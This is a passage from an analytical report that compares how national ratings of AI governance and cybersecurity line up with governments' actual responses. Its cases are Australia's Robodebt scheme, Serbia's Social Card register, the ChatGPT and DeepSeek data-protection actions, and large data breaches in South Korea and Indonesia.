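Nearly all the recognised Dutch victims eventually got compensation. Australia and Serbia show how much that outcome can vary between countries with similar scores. Both governments used automated systems to reclaim or cut welfare benefits. Both also score 100 for Policy Capacity in the 2025 Oxford index, and the only other countries with that score are Britain and Egypt.

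| | Australia | Serbia |
|---|---|---|
| Policy Capacity | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Governance | 79.04 | 78.64 |
| Public Sector Adoption | 82.67 | 83.92 |
| AI Infrastructure | 70.02 | 52.75 |
| Development and Diffusion | 62.70 | 35.78 |
| Resilience | 82.94 | 44.42 |
| Oxford rank, 2025 | 9 | 40 |
| Responsible AI rank, 2026 | 23 | 33 |

Iida and colleagues score Australia and Serbia almost level on AI policy, rules and government use of the technology. Australia ranks 31 places higher because of its computing power, its AI industry and its Resilience score. If Policy Capacity or Governance predicted how a state treats people harmed by its software, the two countries' responses should be similar. Neither rating predates the harm, so this comparison is not a strict test of prediction. Australia did rank 11th on the 2019 Oxford index, while its scheme was still running.

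### How averaging turned wages into debts

Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services tried to recover benefits that it believed it had overpaid, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt. Its software compared the income that people had reported each fortnight while on benefits with the income that their employers had reported to the tax office. A royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, later described the process in an overview that Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints:

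1. When the two figures differed, the department wrote to the person and demanded an explanation. Its staff left the responsible team's phone number out of the letters so that people would have to reply online.
2. If the person did not reply, could not disprove the employer's figure or simply confirmed it, the software divided that figure equally among the fortnights in the period.
3. Wherever the averaged income exceeded what a person could earn without losing benefit, the software recorded an overpayment.
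4. The department added a 10% penalty and collected the money from current benefits, from tax refunds or through debt collectors.

Australian law bases the benefit on what a person actually earns each fortnight, so the second step made the scheme unlawful. Employers did not have to give the exact dates of a job and could report one sum for the whole financial year.

Suppose someone earns A$1,600 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13. They claim benefit only when they have no work and report everything correctly. In this invented example, the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

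| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights with work | 13 fortnights without work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$1,600 | A$0 |
| Benefit paid | A$0 | A$500 |
| Income after averaging | A$800 | A$800 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | Not claimed | A$150 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | A$350 |

The software would calculate an overpayment of 13 × A$350, or A$4,550, and the penalty would raise the demand to A$5,005, even though the person owes nothing.

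If the person had claimed in all 26 fortnights, the error would have been smaller, but there would still have been one. They would still have been entitled to A$6,500, all of it for the fortnights without work, because A$1,600 of income in a fortnight reduces the benefit to zero. Averaging their income would have given an entitlement of 26 × A$150, or A$3,900, and so a false debt of A$2,600. The benefit can't fall below zero, so earning a lot in one fortnight reduces it by less than earning the same money over two.

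Income averaging is accurate only for people with steady incomes, which very few people on benefits have. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* presents an analysis of official data for the royal commission. Among recipients who had earnings, under 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income over a financial year, compared with about 5% on unemployment and student payments and between 5% and 10% on parenting payments.

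Deanna Amato, a local government worker who had claimed a student benefit years earlier, learned of her debt when the department took her whole tax refund of A$1,709.87. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019), the department had sent eight letters to her old address before raising a debt of A$2,754. After she sued, officials asked her former employer and her bank for records, which they could have done at the start, and recalculated the debt as A$1.48.

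Robodebt involved no machine learning. The Centre for Augmented Reasoning's *Robodebt needed more AI, not less* (2023) quotes the centre's director, Anton van den Hengel, describing the scheme as ordinary human decisions applied at scale. He is right that people chose the averaging rule, but the scale caused much of the harm. Before Robodebt, officials checked about 20,000 files a year by hand and contacted employers where necessary. From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notices a week.

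### Five years of warnings

The government received legal advice against averaging before the scheme began, and several more warnings while it ran.

| Date | Warning | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which sets benefits policy, advise that averaging may not comply with the law | In February 2015 officials tell ministers that the plan would need new legislation; by 3 March the proposal for cabinet says it would not |
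| December 2016 to January 2017 | The press reports false debts and a suicide, and the main council of welfare charities writes to the minister | Ministers defend the scheme and attack its critics in the media |
| Early 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, asks whether averaging is legal | A senior official misleads the ombudsman, whose April report raises no doubt about legality |
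| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz advises in a draft that averaging is not permissible | The department never asks for a final version |
| March 2019 | Government solicitors advise, in a case brought by a woman named Masterton, that the debt has no legal basis | The department recalculates her debt as zero, so the court does not rule on averaging |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, a senior legal adviser to the government, reaches the same conclusion | On 19 November the government stops raising debts on averaged income alone |

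The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where people could challenge benefit decisions, also set aside some debts because averaging could not prove them. The department corrected those debts and carried on with the rest. This was easy to do because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so one person's successful appeal did not help others.

The government conceded Amato's case. Her lawyers filed their arguments on 11 November 2019, and eight days later the government stopped relying on averaging alone. On 25 November it admitted that her debt, the penalty and the seizure of her refund were all unlawful, and the Federal Court made orders by agreement on 27 November. This was five years after the first legal advice and almost three years after the press exposed the false debts.

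### Refunds, an inquiry and two settlements

The law firm Gordon Legal started a class action on the day the government changed its policy. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose the claim for the money it had taken, and ministers then promised to refund it. The unlawful debts came to at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each, according to the judge Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*. The government had collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 people. (The royal commission puts the refunds at A$746 million.)

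In June 2021 Murphy also approved a settlement that added about A$112 million to the refunds, or less than A$300 for each person who had paid. He had seen little evidence that ministers or senior officials actually knew the scheme was unlawful, and he thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme produced evidence of what officials knew. A new government set it up in August 2022, three months after the parties that had run Robodebt lost an election. The commission issued 180 notices to produce documents, received more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses. Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quotes the commission's report of 7 July 2023 as calling Robodebt "neither fair nor legal". The report found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the plan to cabinet and later became prime minister,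 had allowed cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the need for legislation had disappeared.

The commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). The NACC's investigation, *Operation Myrtleford*, found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues over the cabinet proposal and the other by misleading the ombudsman. The NACC did not refer either of them for prosecution because their key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial, according to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*. It cleared the other four. They included Morrison, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*.

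The royal commission's documents, many of which had never reached the claimants' lawyers, also supported a new claim of misfeasance in public office. This claim requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or recklessly ignored the possibility. Two victims applied in September 2024 to appeal against the 2021 settlement, and the government agreed to a new one a year later. The judge approved it on 23 June 2026 in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). The government will pay up to A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is compensation and the rest covers legal and administrative costs. Because the parties settled, no court has decided whether officials committed misfeasance.

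About 125,000 people have registered for a share of the settlement, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). After A$35 million goes to the company that financed the appeal, an average of about A$3,500 remains for each person. Anyone who repaid more than they owed can take A$1,750 without further proof. People who paid nothing, or paid no more than they turned out to owe, can get A$1,000 if they show that the debt caused them a loss.

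Claimants can choose an individual assessment instead, which allows up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. Close relatives can also claim if they became ill after a death to which a debt contributed. The administrators expect to make the last payments by the end of July 2028, more than eleven years after the false debts became public.

The new settlement is much more generous than the first, but it may miss many of the people who need it most because, unlike in 2021, people had to register. The 125,000 who registered are equivalent to about 29% of the 433,000 who received unlawful debts. One objector told the court that poor and marginalised people were unlikely to realise they had to apply.

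### Serbia's Social Card

Serbia's Social Card is a register that since March 2022 has combined official records on the income, property, work and households of people who claim welfare. Social work centres use it when deciding who qualifies for financial social assistance, which is worth about €100 a month.

More than 60,000 people lost this assistance in the register's first four years, according to A 11 Initiative's *Social Card continues to push poor people out* (2026). A 11 Initiative is a Belgrade human rights group that campaigns against the register and asks the labour ministry for new figures every year. Social workers told the group that the system does not let them examine a family's circumstances directly and in time, and that it imposes decisions that often go against the interests of the poorest people.

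The group says that exactly 2,756 people lost assistance in the year to 1 March 2026, but this is the net fall in recipients, from 152,982 to 150,226. New recipients offset some of the departures, so the number who lost assistance could be much higher. Some of those who left may have found work, moved abroad or died, so the number who lost it wrongly could also be lower. If the total of 60,000 is a net fall as well, Serbia had about 210,000 recipients when the register began, and the number has since fallen by nearly three in ten.

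The timing of the fall is better evidence against the register. Roma Times' *Serbia social cards 22,000 people left without help* reports that about 22,000 people lost assistance in the first six months, which would be about one recipient in ten. Poverty rarely falls that quickly, so the new system probably caused most of the drop. This does not show how many of the 22,000 had qualified under the law, and the ministry did not explain whether the cuts reflected a fairer distribution.

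The losses were very uneven. A 11 Initiative told Roma Times that 90% of people in two Roma settlements had lost their support, and the article singles out people who collect scrap for a living. Amnesty International reported in 2023 that Roma people and people with disabilities were struggling to pay for food and bills after they lost support because of the register.

People can appeal, but there were only 1,818 appeals in four years, equal to about 3% of the people who lost assistance. A 11 Initiative blames a lack of legal aid and poor knowledge of rights. Some people may have accepted the decision because their circumstances really had changed, but this seems unlikely to explain nearly all of the other 97%.

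Campaigners have also challenged the system as a whole, with little result. In April 2022 A 11 Initiative asked the Constitutional Court to review the law behind the register, but the court had not ruled by June 2026. An earlier challenge suggests the wait could last much longer. According to BizLife, the court took eight years to find against a rule that let officials cut assistance for people who refused to work, and its decision was published six months later.

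A 11 Initiative has also been trying to obtain the register's source code and algorithm. When it published *The continuing saga*, it was waiting for the ministry's third decision on the request. In June 2026 it still described the algorithm as undisclosed. Without the code or an independent audit, outsiders can't tell which rule removed a particular family.

Australia looks worse than Serbia in one respect because more is known about its case. The figure of 433,000 people is available because the Australian government had to account for the debts in court. Serbia has no comparable count of wrong decisions, so the comparison suffers from detection bias.

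### The two responses compared

| | Australia | Serbia |
|---|---|---|
| First official act | Ombudsman's report in April 2017, about four months after the press exposed the debts, but it let the scheme continue | No general review or correction by June 2026 |
| Legal force | Binding court orders from November 2019, then a royal commission with powers to compel evidence | Individual appeals only; the constitutional challenge has no ruling |
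| Did the harm stop? | Yes, the government stopped raising debts on averaged income alone in November 2019 | No, the register is still in use |
| Redress | Refunds of about A$750 million, then settlements of A$112 million and up to A$475 million | No general scheme |
| Later rules | Changes to the budget process and to dealings with the ombudsman; rules on automated decisions promised | The Social Card law remains in force |

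Australia did better than Serbia on every row of the table, although its first official act did almost nothing for victims. The two countries have equal scores for Policy Capacity and nearly equal scores for Governance, so neither score would have predicted this difference. The overall ranks and Resilience scores are consistent with it, but so is national income, since Australia is much richer and could afford large refunds.

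The type of harm also made redress easier in Australia. Robodebt rested on one unlawful rule, so one test case undermined all the debts, and refunds only required the government to return money it had a record of taking. In Serbia, each family would have to show that it qualified for the months in which it received nothing. A fairer comparison would pair Australia with a country that reclaimed money on the same basis.

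Australia has also done less well on its promised rules than on redress. The royal commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions, with published algorithms and a clear route to a review, and a body to audit the systems. UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response* records that the government accepted both recommendations. But in *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (March 2026), the independent MP Kate Chaney was still calling for stronger regulation of automated decisions.

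The legal scholar Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms so far protect individuals better but do little about the structural causes. Carney is a former tribunal member whose criticism of averaging helped prompt the 2018 legal advice.

### Which institutions made the difference

The Australian press exposed the false debts within four months of the full launch but could not stop them. The ombudsman, whose job was to check the scheme, relied on what officials said. The tribunal decided individual cases correctly, but the department could ignore its decisions.

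Two court cases, both run by a publicly funded legal aid office, finally changed the government's position. Because of the cases, the department had to ask whether it could defend averaging before a judge, and the Solicitor-General told it that it could not. Amato was seeking to recover A$1,709.87 and could hardly have paid for a Federal Court case herself. The royal commission came too late to stop the harm, but the documents it obtained through its compulsory powers provided the evidence for the second settlement, which was worth four times the first.

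Serbia has some of the same safeguards as Australia. Journalists reported the cuts, a capable legal group took the case to the highest court, and freedom of information law at least produced yearly totals. But Serbia lacks a court that rules within a few years and an inquiry that can force the ministry to hand over its records. Few people who lose assistance have a lawyer to help them appeal.

The ratings cover these institutions only in part. The Responsible AI index covers them better than the Oxford index, and it penalizes Australia, but not Serbia, for harmful government systems. However, redress counts for at most three of its 100 points, and its rule-of-law data barely measure whether a person on €100 a month can get a lawyer. Adams and colleagues found evidence of implementation in only 55% of the cases where a country had an active framework, so a promise to regulate automated decisions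 is a poor predictor of what a country will do.

The recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) suggest more useful things to measure. They include more regard for the work of legal aid offices when the government sets their funding, publication of important first-level tribunal decisions, and a legal duty on officials to assist the ombudsman. A researcher could check whether a country has each of these and measure how long, on average, its highest court takes to decide a challenge to a welfare law. Serbia and Australia would probably differ widely on the last measure.

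Even a rating built this way would miss some of what helped the Australian victims. A new government set up the royal commission to investigate its opponents' scheme, and the previous government might never have set one up if it had won re-election. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, wrote that preventing another Robodebt would depend on "the will of the government of the day".

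## Personal-data leaks, from ChatGPT to national databases

Robodebt and the Social Card each harmed people in one country, under that country's own laws. When a chatbot used worldwide leaks personal data, dozens of authorities face the same fault at once, much as they did with Grok. ChatGPT, made by the US company OpenAI, had such a leak on 20 March 2023.

### What ChatGPT leaked and why

On March 20, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of a stranger's conversations instead of their own. According to OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, the company took the service offline and then found that the same bug had exposed payment details. For nine hours, some paying subscribers could see another subscriber's name, email and postal address, card type, expiry date and the last four digits of the card number.

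The fault lay in how ChatGPT fetched information about its users:

1. To save time, the server kept copies of user information in a fast temporary store and reached that store through a shared pool of connections.
2. Each connection worked like two queues, with a request going in on one side and the answer coming out on the other.
3. If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the answer, the answer stayed in the outgoing queue.
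4. The next request on that connection, from a different user, picked up the leftover answer. Usually the data had the wrong form and the user got an error. Sometimes the form matched, and the user saw someone else's data.

OpenAI changed its server at 1 a.m. Pacific time, which caused a surge of cancelled requests. The bug was in a free software library that many other companies use.

The payment details of 1.2% of subscribers active in those nine hours may have been visible. OpenAI thinks very few of them had their data seen, because another subscriber had to open a misdirected confirmation email or click through to the page for managing a subscription. That is the company's own estimate, but the national counts are also small, at 687 people in South Korea and 440 in Italy.

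The OECD's *OpenAI Fined for ChatGPT Data Breach Exposing South Korean Users' Personal Information* (2023), an entry in the organisation's incident monitor, classifies the leak as an AI incident. This is a broad use of the term, since the language model worked normally and any busy website using the same library could have had the same fault. The authorities still had to find out who was affected and whether the company had reported the leak in time, as they would have done if the model itself had revealed the data.

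### Five authorities, one fault

| Country | First act on ChatGPT | Main ground | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 30 March 2023, temporary ban | Training data, missing information for users, no age check | €15 million fine in 2024, annulled in March 2026 |
| South Korea | March 2023, inquiry | Late report of the leak | Fine of 3.6 million won in July 2023 |
| Canada | 4 April 2023, investigation | Collecting data without consent | Finding against OpenAI in May 2026 |
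| Spain | 13 April 2023, preliminary inquiry | Possible breaches of EU privacy law | No decision of its own by March 2026 |
| Japan | Early June 2023, warning | Sensitive data, no notice in Japanese | No penalty |

Only South Korea and Italy penalised OpenAI over the leak. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) opened its inquiry without waiting for a complaint and finished it in four months. According to Asia Business Daily's *User Personal Information Leak*, the commission's technical experts concluded that OpenAI had not neglected the precautions one could normally expect. The commission therefore did not penalise OpenAI for poor security, but fined it about €2,500 for failing to report the leak within 24 hours of learning of it. The commission also found that OpenAI's privacy policy existed only in English and named no clear representative in South Korea, and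 it recommended changes.

The other three authorities had a different concern, to which the leak had only drawn attention. Canada's privacy commissioner acted on a complaint that OpenAI was collecting personal information without consent, and three provincial commissioners soon joined the case. They took three years to conclude that ChatGPT had collected users' data without valid consent from the start, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). Spain's authority asked the European Data Protection Board, where the EU's national authorities coordinate, to take up ChatGPT, and the board set up a task force on 13 April. Japan's commission told OpenAI not to collect sensitive data, such as medical histories, without permission.

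The ratings do not explain which countries acted first. The last Oxford index before the leak, published in December 2022, placed Canada fifth, South Korea sixth and Japan ninth, with Italy and Spain outside the top ten. If Italy and Spain count as tied, the rank correlation between the index order and the order in which the countries first acted is −0.05. It rises to 0.21 if the South Korean inquiry, which also began in March, came before the Italian ban. Both are close to zero, and five countries are too few to establish much.

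### Italy's ban and the fate of its fine

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, banned OpenAI from processing Italians' data ten days after the leak. It could act that quickly because its president may issue an urgent order alone and have the other members ratify it later, as they did on 8 April. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that fined OpenAI, lists the reasons for the ban. OpenAI had not told people that it collected their data, had no legal basis for training its models on it, produced inaccurate statements about real people, and did not check users' ages.

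OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy, where it had 1.8 million monthly users. On 11 April the Garante offered to suspend the ban if OpenAI met nine conditions, and the service returned on 28 April.

OpenAI had fixed the leak on the day it appeared, before the ban. The ban led the company to publish an explanation of how it trains its models on personal data, give European users a form for objecting to this, and begin asking new users for their date of birth. Some of these changes also benefited people outside Italy, just as the pressure over Grok may have benefited people outside Indonesia and Malaysia. The 440 Italians affected by the leak received an email from OpenAI but no compensation.

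One of the Garante's conditions was that OpenAI run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May and agree the content with the regulator first. OpenAI instead arranged a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer and bought notices in two papers, and the Garante objected that it had not been consulted.

This failure cost OpenAI far more than the leak did. The €15 million fine consisted of:

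- €9 million for the training data, the missing information and the lack of age checks
- €5.68 million for not running the campaign properly
- €320,000 for not reporting the leak to the Garante

The leak therefore accounts for about 2% of the total. The Garante rated the violation as minor because few people were affected, OpenAI fixed the bug quickly, and the company had reported the leak to an authority, though the wrong one. OpenAI had notified Ireland's data protection commission on 23 March, while it was setting up an Irish subsidiary, and said it assumed the commission would inform the other authorities. The Italian penalty for failing to notify the Garante was still more than a hundred times the South Korean fine, although the leak affected fewer people in Italy.

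The outcome of the case later depended on OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. Under the one-stop-shop rule of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, a company based in one member state answers mainly to that state's authority for processing that affects several states. OpenAI had no base in the EU when the leak happened, so every national authority could act. It founded the Irish company four days after the leak, and Ireland's data protection commission recognised it as OpenAI's European base on 15 February 2024. The Garante had opened formal proceedings for a fine 20 days before that, and it issued the fine in November 2024.

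Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. The judge relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board. Under that opinion, if a company sets up a European base while a case is pending, the case moves to the authority of that country, unless the first authority has already reached a final decision. The Garante argued that this rule applied only to ongoing violations, and that it had fined OpenAI for violations that had ended by February 2024. It had sent the ongoing matters to Ireland.

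The judge rejected this for two main reasons. First, the opinion says that the question arises "mainly" with continuing violations, which does not exclude finished ones. Second, separating finished violations from continuing ones would force a court to examine the substance of a case before knowing who was entitled to decide it. She added that other authorities with open cases had passed their files to Ireland.

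The reasoning is hard to fault on procedure, but it meant that no court considered whether OpenAI had broken the law. That question now falls to Ireland's data protection commission, which had asked OpenAI about the leak in April 2023 and received an answer two weeks later. The commission has a reputation for being slow. PPC Land reports that an EU court ruled in January 2025 that the commission had been wrong to refuse to investigate a May 2018 complaint about Meta. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the annulled fine as the only final decision of its kind in Europe.

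In April 2023, Italy's response looked fast and legally forceful. By 2026, it still looked fast but no longer had legal force. South Korea is outside the EU, so its case could not move to another authority, and its small fine did not depend on European agreement about who was in charge. Italy's weakness here comes from how the EU divides up the work, which a national score cannot reflect.

### DeepSeek, two years later

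The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 chatbot model on 20 January 2025, and millions of people downloaded the app within days. Researchers at the security company Wiz soon found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with over a million lines of records that included users' chats. Most authorities, however, were concerned that DeepSeek stored its users' data in China.

| Country | First act on DeepSeek | What followed |
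|---|---|---|
| Italy | 28 January 2025, questions to the company | Ban on processing Italians' data on 30 January |
| South Korea | 31 January, questions to the company | New downloads suspended from 15 February to 28 April |
| Japan | 3 February, public notice that Chinese law applies to the data | No ban |
| Canada | 6 February, ban on federal government devices | No general ban |
| Spain | No order of its own in early 2025 | Joint work through the European task force |

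Italy again imposed a ban ten days after the triggering event, this time on DeepSeek. DeepSeek had no base in the EU, so the Garante was free to act, as it had been with OpenAI in March 2023. DeepSeek told the Garante that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it, which prompted the ban.

South Korea went further than it had in 2023. The PIPC persuaded DeepSeek to stop new downloads while it examined the app, though existing users kept access. In April it reported that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including what they typed, to companies abroad without the users' consent. DeepSeek changed its privacy policy and the app returned to the stores.

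The order in which the five countries acted on ChatGPT matches the order for DeepSeek fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.7. With only five countries, a match at least that close would occur by chance about one time in nine. The DeepSeek order also credits Canada with a ban on government devices that came from the department that manages the civil service, not from the privacy commissioner. Still, for these five countries, an authority's response to ChatGPT was a better guide to its response to DeepSeek than its country's governance rank.

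This is probably because the same people and powers were still in place. The Garante had an emergency procedure and regularly used it. Its annual report (Garante Privacy, 2026) records another example, a formal warning about services such as Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff that can fake a person's voice or image. The warning was addressed to users of those services, so it put less pressure on the companies than the earlier bans had.

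### Two countries in the top tier for cybersecurity

The next three breaches were not AI incidents. They belong in the comparison because the ITU's Global Cybersecurity Index is meant to rate countries' breach response, based on their cybersecurity laws, response teams, agencies and training. If its ratings don't distinguish good responses from bad ones, there is less reason to expect the newer AI ratings to do so.

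The 2024 edition put both South Korea and Indonesia in the top tier, which requires at least 95 points out of 100. It came out in September 2024, after the Indonesian attack, so the 2020 edition is safer to use for Indonesia. That edition ranked South Korea joint fourth with 98.52 points and Indonesia 24th with 94.88. Based on either edition, one would expect both countries to be well prepared.

In June 2024, attackers got into Indonesia's temporary national data centre in Surabaya, which many ministries and local governments shared. They began to switch off its security software on the night of 17 June and encrypted its files on 20 June. At least 210 public bodies lost services, and passengers queued at airports because the immigration system had failed. Four days after the encryption, the government confirmed that the attack was ransomware, which locks up data until the victim pays, and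 that the attackers wanted US$8 million. It refused to pay.

The head of the national cyber agency then told parliament that only about 2% of the data in the centre had a backup. Immigration services recovered within days by moving to a commercial cloud provider, but other services took weeks. Part of the recovery depended on a decryption key that the attackers released for free in early July, with an apology.

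South Korea's two largest breaches of 2025 were thefts of personal data from companies. SK Telecom, the biggest mobile operator, discovered in April that intruders had taken the data that identifies subscribers' SIM cards. The intruders had been in its systems since 2021. The Personal Information Protection Commission counted 23,244,649 affected users, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Telecom Fined Record 134.8 Billion KRW* (2025).

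Coupang, South Korea's largest online retailer, reported a leak on 20 November 2025. It first said the leak affected about 4,500 accounts, then raised the figure to nearly 34 million nine days later. Choi (2026), in *PIPC Imposes Record Fine of Up to 625 Billion Won on Coupang*, reports a final count of 33.22 million members and 4.34 million non-members, and says the leak lasted from April to November.

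| | SK Telecom | Coupang | Indonesia's data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected | 23.2 million users | 37.5 million people | At least 210 public bodies |
| Before discovery | Nearly four years | About seven months | Days |
| Disclosure | Public notice about three days after discovery; confirmation to each user in July | Full scale public after nine days | Ransomware confirmed after four days |
| Recovery | Free new SIM cards, no new customers for about seven weeks | Service never stopped | Days for immigration, weeks for others |
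| Penalty | 134.8 billion won | 624.7 billion won | No fine; a senior official resigned |
| Redress | Discounts and free data | Vouchers for its own services | No general scheme |

South Korea's authorities responded much more forcefully. According to Digital Today's *Coupang hit with 624.7 billion won fine over personal data breach* (2026), the PIPC began investigating the day after Coupang reported the breach. It found that the company had been careless with the digital keys that prove a user has logged in, and that it had obstructed the investigation. The PIPC also ordered Coupang to notify the non-members whose data had leaked. The fine came less than seven months after Coupang's report.

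The fines come to about 5,800 won for each person affected at SK Telecom and 16,700 won at Coupang, but they are hard to compare directly because Coupang's also covers the collection of 11.17 million members' activity on other companies' sites and apps without permission. The Korea Times (2026) reports a debate over whether the fines are proportionate, since the matchmaking company Duo got a much lighter penalty for leaking highly sensitive information. Reuters' *South Korea fines Coupang $409m in country's largest data breach penalty* (2026) puts Coupang's fine at 1.4% of its 2025 revenue. The commission could have gone about twice as high, to 3% of sales, according to Asia Business Daily's *Coupang Hit with Record 624.9 Billion Won Fine*.

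Neither company accepts its fine. SK Telecom sued in January 2026, a day before the deadline, and Coupang announced a legal challenge on the day the commission published its decision, according to Kim's *Coupang expresses regret over record fine, vows legal challenge* (2026). Coupang's parent is listed in New York, and Fortune's *South Korea fines Coupang record $409 million for data breach* (2026) describes the case as a source of friction with the US government. Given Italy's experience with OpenAI, it would be premature to treat either fine as paid.

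Victims have received less. In November 2025, a mediation committee proposed that SK Telecom pay 300,000 won to each of about 4,000 applicants, but the company refused. Coupang offered vouchers worth 50,000 won per person, usable only at Coupang.

Changes in the law followed the same pattern. South Korea's parliament voted in early 2026 to raise the maximum fine to 10% of sales for the most serious or repeated breaches, too late to apply to Coupang. Indonesia's 2022 data protection law, which requires breaches to be reported within three days, took full effect in October 2024, but a year later the agency meant to enforce it still did not exist. After the attack, the president ordered an audit of the data centres and the government made backups compulsory. In May 2025 prosecutors named five suspects in a corruption case over the data centre's contracts, including the official who had resigned.

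### How much the comparison can bear

Part of the contrast comes from who lost the data. In South Korea, private companies lost it and a public regulator fined them, which governments tend to do willingly. In Indonesia, the state lost its own citizens' data, and no separate authority existed to punish it.

South Korea had a failure of this second kind in September 2025. A battery fire at the government's data centre in Daejeon shut down hundreds of public services and destroyed an online drive where civil servants kept their work files. The drive held 858 terabytes and had no outside backup. Restoring the services took more than a month. South Korea's companies face a far stricter regulator than Indonesia's, but its government did not do obviously better than Indonesia's at looking after its own data, the one point on which the two governments can be compared directly.

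South Korea's top-tier score did not go with few breaches either. In a third large case, in the summer of 2026, the PIPC fined the phone company KT 53.979 billion won and ordered corrections (PIPC, 2026). Detection bias plays a part here, since South Korean companies must report leaks and a commission checks their reports.

The bigger problem is that the index's top tier doesn't distinguish between countries with very different enforcement. Its 46 members include South Korea, which would fine a negligent company, and a country that had no agency to do so. South Korea did rank higher in 2020, but by less than four points out of 100.

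### Studies of cybersecurity scores

Few peer-reviewed studies have tested whether countries with higher cybersecurity scores have better outcomes, and the best known use measures of capacity other than the ITU's tiers. *Cybersecurity Capacity: Does It Matter?*, by William Dutton, Sadie Creese and colleagues (2019), compared 120 countries using existing data. In countries with more capacity, ordinary internet users had fewer problems, such as malware on their computers, even after allowing for wealth and how widely people used the internet. Creese, Dutton and colleagues (2021) again found that capacity was linked to better outcomes, this time in 73 countries for which they had detailed reviews based on interviews with officials, companies and civil society.

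These results support the ratings more than the Korean and Indonesian cases do, particularly because the results do not simply reflect income. But the studies measured infected computers, and infection depends heavily on whether people run old or pirated software. Neither study measured how a government handled a large breach, how long people waited to be told, or whether they were compensated. A comparison at one point in time also can't rule out that countries with safer networks find it easier to build capacity.

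Breach counts would be a worse outcome measure because they depend on how well a country detects breaches. Measures of the response largely avoid this problem, and some are simple to collect. A government could publish the number of days between an intrusion and its discovery, or the share of public data with a working backup, which was about 2% in Surabaya.

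## Studies that compare AI incident counts with ratings

The cybersecurity studies compared national capacity with data on infected computers. The nearest equivalent for AI is a count of the incidents that journalists have reported, and two studies compared such counts with national scores. Neither tested the Oxford index or the Responsible AI index against incidents, but both come closer to a statistical test of the ratings than single cases can.

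### Online government and recorded failures

In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) followed ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. Niu suspects that digital administration keeps some problems from becoming public because its systems deal with them internally.

The incidents come from the AI Incident Database. For each country and year, Niu recorded whether the database held any incident at all. The measure of state capacity is the United Nations' E-Government Development Index, which has three parts: telecommunications, education and skills, and online public services. Niu used the score for online services, which runs from 0 to 1, in this model:

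chance of a recorded incident = the country's own level + b × online services score the year before + c × year

The country's own level accounts for everything that stays the same over the period, such as its language or legal system. The year term allows for a steady rise in incidents across all countries. Niu also describes controls for income per head, urban population and high-technology exports. The coefficient b measures how the chance of a recorded incident changes when a country's online services improve.

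| Outcome | Coefficient on online services | Standard error | Country-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any incident recorded | −1.004 | 0.498 | 80 |
| Any incident recorded (logit model) | −6.337 | 3.190 | 48 |
| Incidents per million people (log) | −0.018 | 0.124 | 80 |

The first row shows that when a country's online services score rises by 0.1, the chance of a recorded incident falls by about 10 percentage points. In the logit model, the odds of a recorded incident fall by nearly half for the same rise. That model can use only the six of the ten countries that had some years with incidents and some without.

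Both estimates are imprecise. With only ten countries, the 95% interval around the first coefficient runs from about −2.1 to 0.1, which includes zero. Niu marks the logit result as significant at the 5% level, but the p-value is about 0.10 in a test that accounts for there being only six countries. The UN publishes its index only every two years, so half of the yearly scores are not new measurements.

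Niu writes in the abstract that the finding holds growth in the AI sector constant. In the published results, however, AI talent is a separate outcome, which rises with a country's education and skills score (0.492, with a standard error of 0.261). For the incident models, the results list only online services, country levels and the year trend. Niu may have included other variables, but readers can't check this from the results.

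Niu uses the Oxford index only in an appendix, as the outcome to be explained. The appendix compares the Oxford scores of "coordinated" market economies such as Germany, where companies, banks and unions cooperate closely, with those of "liberal" ones such as the United States. The coordinated economies scored 4.9 points higher, with a standard error of 3.4, so the difference could be due to chance. Niu did not test whether countries with higher Oxford scores had more or fewer incidents.

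Even the main model could not have resolved that question with a different index, because it compares each country only with itself in other years. This removes the lasting differences between countries, which a ranking is meant to capture.

### Hidden failures or fewer failures

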